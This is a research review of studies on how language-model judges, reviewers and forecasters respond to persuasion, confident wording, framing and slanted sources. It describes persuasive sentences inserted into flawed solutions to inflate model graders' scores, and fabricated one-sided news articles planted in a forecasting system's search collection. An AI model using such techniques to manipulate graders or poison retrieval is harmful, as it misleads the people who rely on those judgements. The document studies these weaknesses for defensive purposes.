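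Models do worse when the text they read leaves out the main result. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1 classify 250 cancer trials as positive or negative, in one condition using only the conclusions. The negative trials that the models mistook for positive tended to have conclusions that omitted the primary endpoint, emphasised improvements in a subgroup, or blurred the line between primary and secondary endpoints. In practice, models are often given only an abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a model to grade how strongly different parts of each article stated its main claim. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion.

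*This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) reports that the way a patient framed a question also changed models' answers, even when the medical evidence was identical.

### Persuading a grader

A wrong mathematical solution stays wrong however its author describes it, so the right judgement is not in doubt. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used questions from six problem collections, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to college level. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors, people checked them, and 14 judge models scored them from 0 to 5. The researchers then added persuasive sentences to the same solutions.

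They used seven techniques. To appeal to consistency, they told the judge that its past assessments had supported this method. To appeal to the majority, they said that about 93% of people agreed with the solution, and to appeal to authority, they said that an expert had validated it. The other four were flattery, pity, reciprocity (the author had worked hard and trusted that the score would reflect it) and identity (a model that values logic would naturally agree).

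The paper's headline figure, an average score increase of up to 8% from persuasion, is the largest in the detailed results, which cover four of the judges. It comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo on one collection, where an appeal to consistency raised the average score from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. Typical effects were smaller. Across the four judges and six collections, appeals to consistency raised scores by an average of 3.55%, appeals to authority by 2.49% and appeals to pity by 0.89%. These averages exclude every case in which the score stayed the same or fell.

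Those omitted cases matter a lot for GPT-4o, whose score rose in 14 of the 42 combinations of technique and collection, compared with 34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Averaged over all 42, persuasion lowered GPT-4o's scores by about 0.7%. The appeal to the majority lowered them on every collection, by 2.6% to 6.5%. GPT-4o may have been penalising obvious manipulation, as a vigilant grader would, but appeals to consistency and reciprocity still raised its scores more often than not.

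Hwang and colleagues conclude that all 14 judges are vulnerable and that being larger does little to protect a model. Llama 3.1 70B raised its scores in more cases than the 8B version, and GPT-4o in more than GPT-4o Mini. But they counted any rise as a successful attack, and they compared each persuasive solution only with the same solution without the persuasive sentence. They had no version with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, so it is hard to tell whether a rise of half a percent comes from the persuasion or from adding any sentence at all.

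The larger and better-supported effects came from combining techniques. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, combining appeals to consistency and identity raised scores by 5.8% to 10.6%. The same judge also compared pairs of solutions, with persuasion added to only one. Solution A won 36% of comparisons without persuasion and 42% with an appeal to consistency. Solution B's share barely changed, from 41% to 40.5%, so the extra wins came mostly from comparisons that had been ties.

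Hwang and colleagues tested two remedies on one model and one collection. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution helped a little against appeals to consistency and pity, but not against appeals to identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse, because the persuasive language appeared in its justification.

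All of these effects are small compared with the judges' errors on the plain solutions. Before any persuasion was added, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave incorrect solutions between 3.88 and 4.40 points out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them between 2.58 and 3.29. Some partial credit is fair when a sound method contains a slip, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's greater leniency raised scores by about a point, several times as much as the most effective single persuasion technique.

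Obvious rhetoric may not be the main danger. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 41 techniques for writing misleading explanations, aimed at judges that also see an image. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric the explanations contained, such as flattery, urgency or appeals to authority. Their ratings agreed closely but had almost no correlation (0.04 at most) with how much each technique misled the judges. An investor who removes the superlatives from a pitch could therefore leave the most misleading part in place.

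### Confident and cautious versions of the same paper

Most authors overstate how certain or original their findings are, but don't flatter the reviewer. Conferences have begun to use language models in reviewing, so researchers have a reason to test how models respond to such overstatement.

The most careful experiment is in *Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). It used 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a cautious version of each paper, with instructions to leave the scientific content unchanged. The confident version had more boosters (words that stress certainty), and the cautious one had more hedges, such as "appears" or "may". Six models then reviewed the versions one at a time and gave each an overall rating from 1 to 10. A rating above 4.5 counted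 as acceptance.

| Reviewer model | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Mean rating (confident / cautious) | Only the confident version accepted | Only the cautious version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 / 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 / 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 / 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
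| Gemma3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 / 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 / 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 / 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models scored the confident version higher on average, by 0.1 to 0.8 points, and the difference was statistically significant for each. These differences are modest, but they can decide the outcome for papers near the acceptance threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident form. Gemma3 and Qwen3 VL rated nearly everything well above the threshold, so wording almost never changed their decisions.

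Reviews also vary by chance. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had the models review the same papers repeatedly, the ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for four of the models, 0.85 for GLM4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini. This explains why Gemini's decisions changed so often in both directions.

In a second comparison, Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in styles typical of native and non-native writers of English, both grammatical. No reviewer had a significant preference, and average ratings were nearly identical. To check that the test could have found a bias, the researchers told three of the reviewers to give substantial weight to style, and all three then clearly preferred the native version.

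Cautious wording lowered scores more than confident wording raised them. Compared with the original papers, the cautious versions scored significantly lower with all six reviewers, but the confident versions scored significantly higher only with GPT-5.5 and Gemma3. Similarly, in further tests on three of the models, adding hedges to confident papers lowered the ratings of all three, whereas removing boosters had a significant effect only on Claude. The originals were already fairly confident, with 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones. The big differences in the table therefore come largely from an unusually cautious style that few authors would choose.

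Penalising hedges may be reasonable. Authors want their papers accepted, so they have little reason to admit doubt unless they feel it, and a rational reader should take the admission seriously. Authors can add boosters whether or not they are confident, so boosters should count for little. The reviewers behaved this way to some extent. The same reasoning supports Chen and colleagues' view that adding a hedge changes the substance of a claim. Macharla Vasu and colleagues print a sample from their own introduction in two versions. Papers with different styles "invariably" differ in quality in the confident version but "tend" to differ in the cautious one, which is a different claim. An automated check also found the cautious versions less factually consistent with the originals.

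But the reviewers had the whole paper, including the methods and results, so a good reviewer could have judged the evidence directly and relied less on the authors' confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident wording, yet it also agreed most closely with human reviewers on the original papers. By the measure used, it agreed with the humans more than they agreed with one another. A judge can therefore perform well on average and still be swayed by style.

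Other rewriting experiments mostly found an effect in the same direction. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that model reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points after a model rewrote 60 ICLR papers using a simple prompt. This result is harder to interpret because humans wrote the originals and a model wrote the new versions. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that model reviewers inflate the scores of papers with the style of model-written text, so the rise may come more from that preference than from any added optimism. Macharla Vasu and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same model write both versions.

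Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, describe two more studies. In one, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 120 ICLR papers to make their novelty claims more assertive or more cautious. Assertive claims generally raised the scores of five model reviewers and cautious ones generally lowered them, though the effects varied by model. In the other, a researcher repeatedly paraphrased the abstracts of 640 manuscripts, using the reviewers' scores as feedback. Ratings of the full papers went up even though only the abstracts had changed.

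Kousha and Thelwall looked for the same pattern in 99,245 published articles from the UK's 2021 national research assessment. About 17.5% of the abstracts contained a phrase that signals novelty. ChatGPT rated these articles 0.080 to 0.106 points higher than the others on a four-point scale, depending on the broad field. Kousha and Thelwall acknowledge that these articles may really have been more original. They had only departmental averages of expert scores, not scores for individual articles, but relative to those averages ChatGPT still tended to favour abstracts with novelty claims.

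### Measuring rhetoric separately from results

Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, measured an abstract's rhetoric by comparing it with other possible abstracts of the same work. A count of bold words can't separate hype from good science, because strong results justify strong claims. They extracted the methods, experiments and results from 8,485 ICLR submissions and had a model write 30 new abstracts for each, using a different persona for every abstract, from cautious to visionary. GPT-4o then compared the real abstract with each of the 30 and chose which of the two made the stronger claims.

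A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns these choices into a score. It gives each abstract a strength π, such that

P(abstract A makes the stronger claims than abstract B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If A has a strength, π, of 3 and B has a strength of 1, the judge should pick A three times out of four. The rhetorical score is the logarithm of π. Because all the abstracts in a comparison describe the same results, a high score means the author claimed more than other writers would have with the same material. The majority vote of human annotators matched GPT-4o's choice 88.4% of the time.

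The scores had essentially no correlation with ICLR reviewers' ratings of the papers (−0.015), but they did predict later attention. One extra point of rhetoric was associated with about 24 more citations, after controlling for review ratings, year and subfield, while one extra point in the average review rating was associated with about 89. Qiu and colleagues suggest that reviewers read the whole paper, while the wider audience often sees only the abstract.

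*Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026), another study of ICLR reviews, at first found a penalty for promotional language, but 71.8% of its list of "hype" words turned out to be standard vocabulary. When the list was limited to truly promotional words, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.27). In a study of 15,328 papers from *Nature Communications*, *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) found that stronger promotion was associated with more positive reviews of highly novel papers and more disagreement among reviewers of moderately novel ones.

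The studies of human and model reviewers aren't comparable enough to show that humans resist rhetoric and models don't. The human studies are correlational, and if weaker papers tend to have bolder abstracts, the weakness and the boldness could cancel out in the ratings. Most of the model studies are experiments that present the same paper in two styles. Boutron's abstracts are the exception, since people and models rated the same pairs. The experts' judgements also shifted, but less than the models' did.

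Qiu and colleagues also found that the average abstract has become much bolder since 2023, and they link the increase to the use of language models for writing. Among submissions from 2024 and 2025, they estimate that models wrote 20.9% of the text in the boldest tenth of abstracts and 9.0% in the least bold tenth. Two-thirds of their 30 personas produced bolder text than the human authors had written, and cautious personas were much harder to create than bold ones. An author who asks a model to draft a pitch or an abstract may therefore, without asking for it, get a more favourable presentation than they would have written themselves.

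## Do probability estimates move with the way a case is described?

Probabilities are easier to check than a rating of 7 out of 10 for a treatment, because nobody has defined what a 7 means. The probabilities a model gives for a venture's success and failure should add up to 100%, and Bayes' rule limits how far a new fact should move them. Once the outcome is known, anyone can score the forecast. Most of the experiments use short invented cases with no advocate in them, so they show how easily an estimate moves rather than how far a founder could push it.

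### Asking about success and asking about failure

Each inverted pair in Cho and Koshiyama's OptimismBench has one question about success and one about failure, asked in separate calls. In one scenario, a student has attended most classes and revised for a final exam, but still finds some topics less familiar. GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. These add up to 92, so the Skew is −8. Over all 60 scenarios, though, its answers added up to 110 on average, so Cho and Koshiyama count it as optimistic.

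The two answers can be examined separately for six of the models. Averaging P(success) with 100 − P(failure) cancels out any tendency to overrate whichever outcome the question names. The last column of the table shows this combined estimate, calculated from Cho and Koshiyama's averages.

| Model | Skew | P(success) | P(failure) | Combined chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | 57.3% | 55.8% | 51% |
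| GPT-5.4 | +9.7 | 54.2% | 55.5% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 | 49.8% | 56.4% | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | +5.0 | 53.8% | 51.2% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | +3.8 | 48.1% | 55.6% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 | 43.4% | 48.9% | 47% |

The combined estimates are only about five points apart. Gemini Pro 3.1 counts as optimistic by its Skew but has the lowest combined estimate of the six, slightly below that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which counts as pessimistic. Three of the five models that count as optimistic gave failure a higher probability than success.

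These figures don't show which model is right, because the student is fictional and there is no result to check. Skew does show that the estimate depends on how the question is asked. An investor who asked GPT-5.4-mini for the chance of success would get 57% on average, while one who asked for the chance of failure would infer a 44% chance of success. This 13-point gap arises without any advocacy.

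Models are similarly unstable on questions with a known right answer. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) held the evidence fixed in legal, financial and medical cases and varied the wording of the question, for example by naming a wrong answer. Nine open models could be accurate on average and still almost never answer every version of a case correctly. Answering every version correctly is a harsh test because a typical case has about 60 yes-or-no versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 60 right in fewer than 5% of cases.

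Cho and Koshiyama also looked for the source of the tilt. They compared 11 base models, which are trained only to predict text, with their chat versions, which had further training (post-training) to turn them into assistants. Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. In one small Gemma model, it rose from −17.5 to +36.0. Post-training can evidently move the score far in either direction. But we can't tell from Skew alone whether post-training made the Llama models more optimistic or just more likely to give any event a high probability. The comparison is also less reliable for the two larger Llama models, because only about 60% of the base versions' answers were in a usable format.

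Changing the scenario from "a person" to "you" or "a close friend" moved the two tested models' estimates by less than 2 points, so sycophancy doesn't seem to explain the scores.

Asking for a recommendation had a much larger effect. In a small pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model how strongly, from 0 to 100, it would recommend an action and, separately, the alternative. Six of the seven had a negative Skew, as low as −69.6 for Llama 3.3 70B, whose two scores added up to only about 30. Llama therefore recommended both courses only weakly, including the safer one, although Cho and Koshiyama describe the negative Skew as caution.

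### An added sentence, a base rate and a warning

OptimismBench's narrative test is the part of the benchmark closest to a founder's pitch. Adding one favourable sentence to a scenario raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet by 13 to 15 points, and adding one unfavourable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. In a scenario about a start-up's cash reserves, for example, the added sentence was either that the firm had kept several customers for multiple contract cycles or that its expenses were growing almost as quickly as its revenue.

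Because the added sentences are evidence as well as framing, the 13 to 15 points are an upper limit on absorption in this test. If the added evidence justified a rise of 10 points, only 3 to 5 points could be due to absorption.

A rise of that size is reasonable if the sentence came from a neutral source. In the earlier example of the ten checks, one positive result multiplies the odds of success by 1.75, which raises an estimate from 50% to 64%. But if the founders had run all ten checks and reported only one positive result, a wary reader would barely change their estimate, because nearly every bad firm could do the same. The models may have been right to trust the narrator of a test scenario, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have trusted a founder as much.

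Adding evidence also sometimes moved estimates in the wrong direction. Cho and Koshiyama gave five models sequences of evidence that became steadily more favourable or unfavourable, so the estimates should have risen or fallen with each step. In English, between 28% and 33% of the steps went the wrong way. Favourable sentences raise estimates a lot on average, but a founder who adds another good fact to a pitch can't count on a higher estimate.

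The Skew vanished when a scenario stated a base rate, but in those 15 control items the stated figure was the answer. One was the chance of drawing a heart from a pack of cards, and another was the chance that a venture capitalist would invest, given that 10% of applicants succeed. An investor has the harder task of starting from 10% and deciding how much the details of a particular pitch should change it. A model could get every control item right and still raise its estimate from 10% to 40% because a founder sounded enthusiastic.

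Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate the chance of good outcomes and told it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell by 3.6 points, from 49.5% to 46.0% (the figures are rounded). They say this accounts for only about a third of the model's Skew of 10. That would be true if the mean covered only the questions about success and the answers about failure stayed the same. If it covered both kinds of question, the same fall would cut the Skew by about 7. The test covered only one model, and the warning was about the model's own optimism rather than anyone else's.

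### Something you learned, or something someone said

A cleaner way to test discounting is to keep the added sentence the same and change only its source. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) did this with short descriptions of everyday scenes. The model first estimated the probability of a statement about the scene. In a separate call, it made the estimate again with one extra sentence, written by people to make the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The extra sentence followed the words "Here is something else you learned" half of the time and "Someone said that" the other half.

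Jhang ran the test in 15 configurations, each a particular model with particular settings. When the sentence was presented as something the model had "learned", estimates moved in the intended direction by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 points. When it was presented as something someone had said, the movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller in 13 of the configurations. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5 4B, showed no clear difference.

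The people who wrote the sentences had marked only the direction in which each should move the estimate, so Jhang doesn't say whether any of these movements was too large or too small. A simple calculation gives some idea. Suppose a fact would raise an estimate from 50% to 75%, and the reader thinks an anonymous speaker is right 80% of the time. If a false report would leave the estimate at 50%, the reader should answer

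0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%

and so move by 20 points instead of 25, a reduction of a fifth. In the 13 configurations, the reductions ranged from about 11% to 37%. On this reading, the models behaved as if such reports were true between 63% and 89% of the time. That seems a sensible amount of trust to place in a stranger with nothing to gain, but too much to place in someone who chose which facts to pass on. The speaker in this experiment had no known motive, so whether models discount further when they can see one is a separate question.

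The reductions also depended on which way the sentence pointed. The table shows the average change in points for five of the configurations.

| Model | Opposing sentence, learned | Opposing sentence, reported | Supporting sentence, learned | Supporting sentence, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −24.7 | −16.5 | +25.9 | +23.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −18.6 | −13.9 | +25.4 | +24.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | −28.7 | −23.5 | +27.9 | +24.9 |
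| gpt-oss-120b | −17.3 | −17.2 | +17.8 | +16.1 |
| OLMo-2 7B | −25.6 | −25.7 | +14.4 | +4.7 |

The three commercial models discounted hearsay more when it counted against the statement than when it supported it. Nearly everything in a pitch supports the claim that the firm will succeed, so if the pattern carried over to pitches, these models would reduce a rise of 25 points or more by only 1 to 3 points. This extension is speculative because Jhang noticed the pattern after seeing the results and did not test it statistically, and OLMo-2 shows the opposite.

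Reported sentences also moved more estimates in the wrong direction. The share of such reversals rose from 7.9% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and it rose in all seven configurations for which Jhang gives the comparison. He concludes that reporting changes the direction of some updates as well as shrinking them. Random variation could explain part of the rise in reversals. The estimates before and after the sentence came from separate calls, and repeating the same prompt changed the answer by an average of 2.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9.6 for Qwen3 8B. If reporting brings the true movement closer to zero, the same amount of noise will reverse the measured direction more often.

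Some reversals are much too large for that. In a scene with two college football players, the extra sentence claimed that the players were all ten years old. Gemma 4 26B lowered its estimate from 80% to 0% when the claim was worded as something it had "learned", and raised it to 100% when the claim was worded as something someone had said. Jhang suggests that the model dismissed the claim as incompatible with the scene. That would explain a return to 80%, but not a rise above it. He also suggests that a model may have learned to treat "someone said" as a hint that the opposite is true, because people often use the phrase when they don't quite believe what they are passing on.

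The answer format can matter more than the source. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of a single number, far fewer answers fell near 0% or 100%. But a "learned" sentence also moved the estimates less on average: the movement dropped from 18.6 to 10.7 points for Qwen3 8B and from 20.0 to 6.3 for OLMo-2. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average movement changed by less than 4 points. An experimenter who switched a small model to the five-estimate format might find that an advocate's wording moved it less and wrongly conclude that it had become harder to persuade.

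### The same odds described as a gain or a loss

The wording of a document can change a model's advice even when the document states the probability outright and leaves nothing to estimate. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal disputes. In one, a user is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's start-up. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it won't. The user then asks what to do, and the model answers yes, no or uncertain.

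Across seven models and four levels of probability, the recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases. Almost all of these changes were into or out of "uncertain", and only 0.63% of cases switched between yes and no. Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" on the gain version to no on the loss version, and another 681 went from yes to "uncertain". These two patterns make up 92% of the changes, and in both the gain version received the more favorable recommendation. The recommendation changed most often with GPT-4o-mini, in 63% of cases. The rate for the other six models ranged from 22% to 33%, with GPT-5 at 33% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 23%.

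Random variation between runs explains little of this. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational wording, recommendations differed in 34.3% of comparisons between the gain and loss versions, compared with 7.1% of comparisons between repeated runs of the same prompt.

The models also rated how risky each action was, from 1 to 5. The loss version raised the rating by 0.29 points on average, by 0.54 when the chance of success was 20%, and by 0.11 when it was 80%. Favourable wording therefore helped most when the chance of success was lowest. A founder whose firm has a 20% chance of success would gain more by describing the odds in terms of success than a founder whose firm has an 80% chance.

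Some of the change in advice may be reasonable. As McKenzie and colleagues argue, people choose their words for a reason, and a user who mentions the chance of failure may be more worried about losing the money. The models were advising that user, so greater caution could be sensible even though the odds were the same. This reasoning doesn't apply when an investor's judge model reads a founder's description, because the founder's wording isn't evidence of how much risk the investor can bear.

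The effect almost disappeared when Zhang and colleagues stated both the 60% chance of success and the 40% chance of failure. Recommendations then changed in 6.7% of cases, about as often as between repeated runs of one prompt, compared with 34.2% for the conversational versions. Kühberger likewise found that the framing effect in people disappeared when the description was complete. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the wording helped much less, leaving a rate of 22.8%. Zhang and colleagues point out that consistent advice can still be bad, and most of their scenarios have no correct answer to compare it with.

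The remedy works because a stated probability has exactly one complement, which a rewriter can work out and add. They can't do the same for "We retained our largest customers" without knowing which customers left.

### One-sided news about real questions

Forecasts about real events can be compared with what happened, so researchers can test whether slanted information makes them less accurate. Forecasting systems often search for news before they answer, and the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Some earlier studies found no benefit from search, but *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that more advanced search is critical to good performance. According to *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), recent news improved some forecasts and made others worse, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours or the latest reports. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*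 (2025), three smaller models received either the latest news item on a question or every item in order. The full history brought no consistent improvement.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested how deliberately one-sided news affected a forecasting system on 500 questions whose outcomes were already known. The system searched a collection of 17.4 million real articles, using only those available before the forecast date, and gave a probability. For each question, Lu and Zhang had a model write five fabricated news articles that supported one answer and added them to the collection. For comparison, they added five balanced articles on the same subject.

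Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The table gives the results for one model, Qwen2.5 7B, with an ordinary prompt and with a cautious one that stressed base rates and advised the model to discount speculative coverage.

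| Articles added | Ordinary prompt: mean change in points | Ordinary prompt: Brier score | Cautious prompt: mean change in points | Cautious prompt: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.250 | – | 0.184 |
| Five balanced | +3.6 | 0.272 | +7.0 | 0.227 |
| Five supporting "yes" | +21.5 | 0.451 | +29.0 | 0.432 |
| Five supporting "no" | −9.7 | 0.217 | −7.7 | 0.177 |

Articles supporting "yes" made the forecasts far less accurate, raising them by about 18 points more than balanced articles did with the ordinary prompt and by 22 points more with the cautious one. Articles supporting "no" made the forecasts slightly more accurate, because 85% of the events never happened and the model's forecasts had been much too high to begin with. An accuracy score alone would therefore not have revealed the harm in this half of the experiment, where the misleading influence of the articles happened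 to offset an existing error.

The cautious prompt improved ordinary forecasts but did not protect against one-sided articles. The cautious system also kept fewer articles, choosing those it rated most relevant to the question. The fabricated articles, which a model had written for the question, averaged 5.8 out of 6 for relevance, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones, so a stricter filter left the system reading mostly fabricated news. The same could happen to an investor's system that searches for information about a young firm, because the founders' own material will usually be the most relevant text it finds.

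Lu and Zhang also varied the publisher named on the articles. Forecasts rose by 21.5 points when the articles carried the name of a major news agency and by 21.2 points when they carried the name of an obscure website. A careful reader would have distinguished between the two sources. Asked whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025, the model went from 15% to 95% after reading fabricated reports of reserve shortfalls, which it treated as confirmed in its reasoning. The prediction market probability was 9%.

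The articles supplied false facts rather than reframing the same facts, and anyone who believed five reports of missing reserves should think insolvency more likely. The model's error was accepting the reports too readily, whoever published them. The test also used small models. Qwen2.5 7B and a second model of similar size, whose forecasts rose by 15.7 points, are far weaker than current commercial systems. After reading the genuine news, both were less accurate than answering 15% to every question would have been.

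Genuine news also raised forecasts. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen's average forecast rose from 33% without articles to 49% with them, although only 15% of the events happened. Journalists write more often about things that might happen than about things that probably won't, so coverage can be misleading even when every report is accurate and nobody intends to persuade.

*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a slant in real reporting on the war in Ukraine. It used 111 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, 65 of which asked whether one side would control a particular place by a certain date. The models forecast how the market price would move, first from only basic information and recent prices, then with English-language news, a price chart, a war map and traders' comments added. The extra material moved forecasts towards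 Russian capture by 2.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.4 for GPT-5-mini and 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the shift for Flash was not statistically significant. These shifts are much smaller than those in the experiment with fabricated articles.

Khandoga and colleagues put more emphasis on another finding, that when the English-language material pushed a forecast towards capture, the push was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. They compare this with the 50% expected from a coin toss and conclude that the error comes mainly from the sources. But 50% is the wrong baseline for these markets, because only three of the 65 territorial questions ended in "yes", and the price of an unlikely event tends to drift down as the deadline approaches, with an occasional large jump upwards. Most upward pushes would therefore turn out wrong even if they were random. This would also explain why the models' downward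 pushes seemed to contain useful information.

Their control is open to the same objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro had training data from after the events, which covered many of the outcomes, yet its upward pushes were also wrong 72% of the time. Khandoga and colleagues take this as evidence that the news caused the errors, rather than the models' lack of information. But downward drift in the prices would also produce a high error rate for a model trained on the outcomes. The result still suggests that the extra material could move a model's estimates away from outcomes in its training data.

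Adding Ukrainian-language military sources reduced the tilt towards Russian capture in all three models that did not know the outcomes. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tilt relative to market prices fell from 0.4 to 0.1 points. Forecasts became more accurate on average, but not for every model, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The new sources included daily reports from the Ukrainian General Staff and posts by military bloggers, some of whom have reasons to describe the front favourably. The tilt may therefore have shrunk because two opposing slants partly cancelled out, in which case a judge that read only the Ukrainian sources could err in the other direction.

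## Can models recognise a source's motive and discount for it?

A founder has an obvious motive, unlike the anonymous speaker in Jhang's experiment. Wu and colleagues tested models' motivational vigilance in three experiments, moving from a laboratory game to real advertising.

### Advice and a secretly observed answer

A remark meant to influence the listener deserves more suspicion than one the listener overhears. Wu and colleagues tested whether models treat the two differently by adapting a game that Watson and Morgan had designed for people. Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more are blue. Player 2 sees a harder version of each picture and makes a guess, then sees either Player 1's advice or Player 1's actual answer, which Player 2 has "spied", and may revise the guess. In the cooperative version, both players earn money if either is right,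 while in the competitive version only the player with more correct answers does.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shifted less towards advice than towards spied answers, as people do. They also shifted more in the cooperative version. When asked to reason step by step, they shifted further towards both advice and spied answers. In three of the four cases, they then moved more than 60% of the way towards Player 1's number, whereas people moved 34% for advice and 37% for spied answers.

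Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning can increase trust in what others say. But some of the extra movement may have been sensible, because the models' first guesses were right only 16% to 43% of the time, compared with 55% for people, and Player 1 had seen a clearer picture. The instructions also told Player 2 that advice did not have to be honest, so the experiment shows that models can act on a stated warning, but not that they would notice a motive by themselves.

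### Sixteen speakers with something to gain

The next experiment used recommendations of credit cards, houses and medicines that Oktar and colleagues had shown to people. Each setting combined four speakers with four incentives, making 16 combinations. In the medical setting, for example, a doctor prescribed a new drug. The doctor was someone the patient had found online, a recommended doctor, a friend or the patient's mother, and had received between $0 and $10,000 from the manufacturer. The language model rated the drug from 0 to 100 for each combination. In separate conversations, it rated how much each doctor cared about the patient and how much the payment would matter to the doctor. Wu and colleagues put the ratings of care and payment into the rational model described earlier and checked whether its predictions matched the language model's ratings of the drug.

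| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
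| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The four large non-reasoning models did well on both measures. The reasoning models did worse, especially when advising a user rather than playing the patient or buyer. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational model fell from 0.79 to −0.14 between these two roles. This is worrying because a judge model normally works for a user. But Wu and colleagues queried the reasoning models only 10 times per condition, compared with at least 40 for the others, and capped their output at 750 tokens (roughly 500 words). Noisier averages and truncated reasoning could both have lowered their correlations.

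A high correlation shows that a model gives higher ratings to more trustworthy speakers, but not that it discounts the others enough. Suppose the rational model's ratings for four speakers are 80, 60, 40 and 20, and a judge's are 80, 77, 74 and 71. The correlation is 1, although the judge has discounted the least trustworthy speaker's recommendation by only 9 points instead of 60. A model could therefore rank near the top of this table and still absorb most of an advocate's optimism.

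### Real sponsored videos

In their last experiment, Wu and colleagues randomly chose 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B details of each video and a transcript of the segment, with brand and product names removed. The models rated the product's quality, how much the deal benefited the channel, and how much the channel cared about its viewers, each in a separate call.

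The researchers tested the three models in two roles, answering either directly or step by step, which gave 12 correlations with the rational model. These ranged from −0.01 to 0.19 and averaged 0.06. The researchers then added a sentence asking the language model to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to its intentions and incentives. All 12 correlations rose, eight of them significantly, and the average reached 0.18. The highest was 0.31, for GPT-4o answering directly on behalf of a user, up from −0.01. Even in that case, the rational model explained only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings, so the prompt recovered little of the ability the models had shown in the short vignettes.

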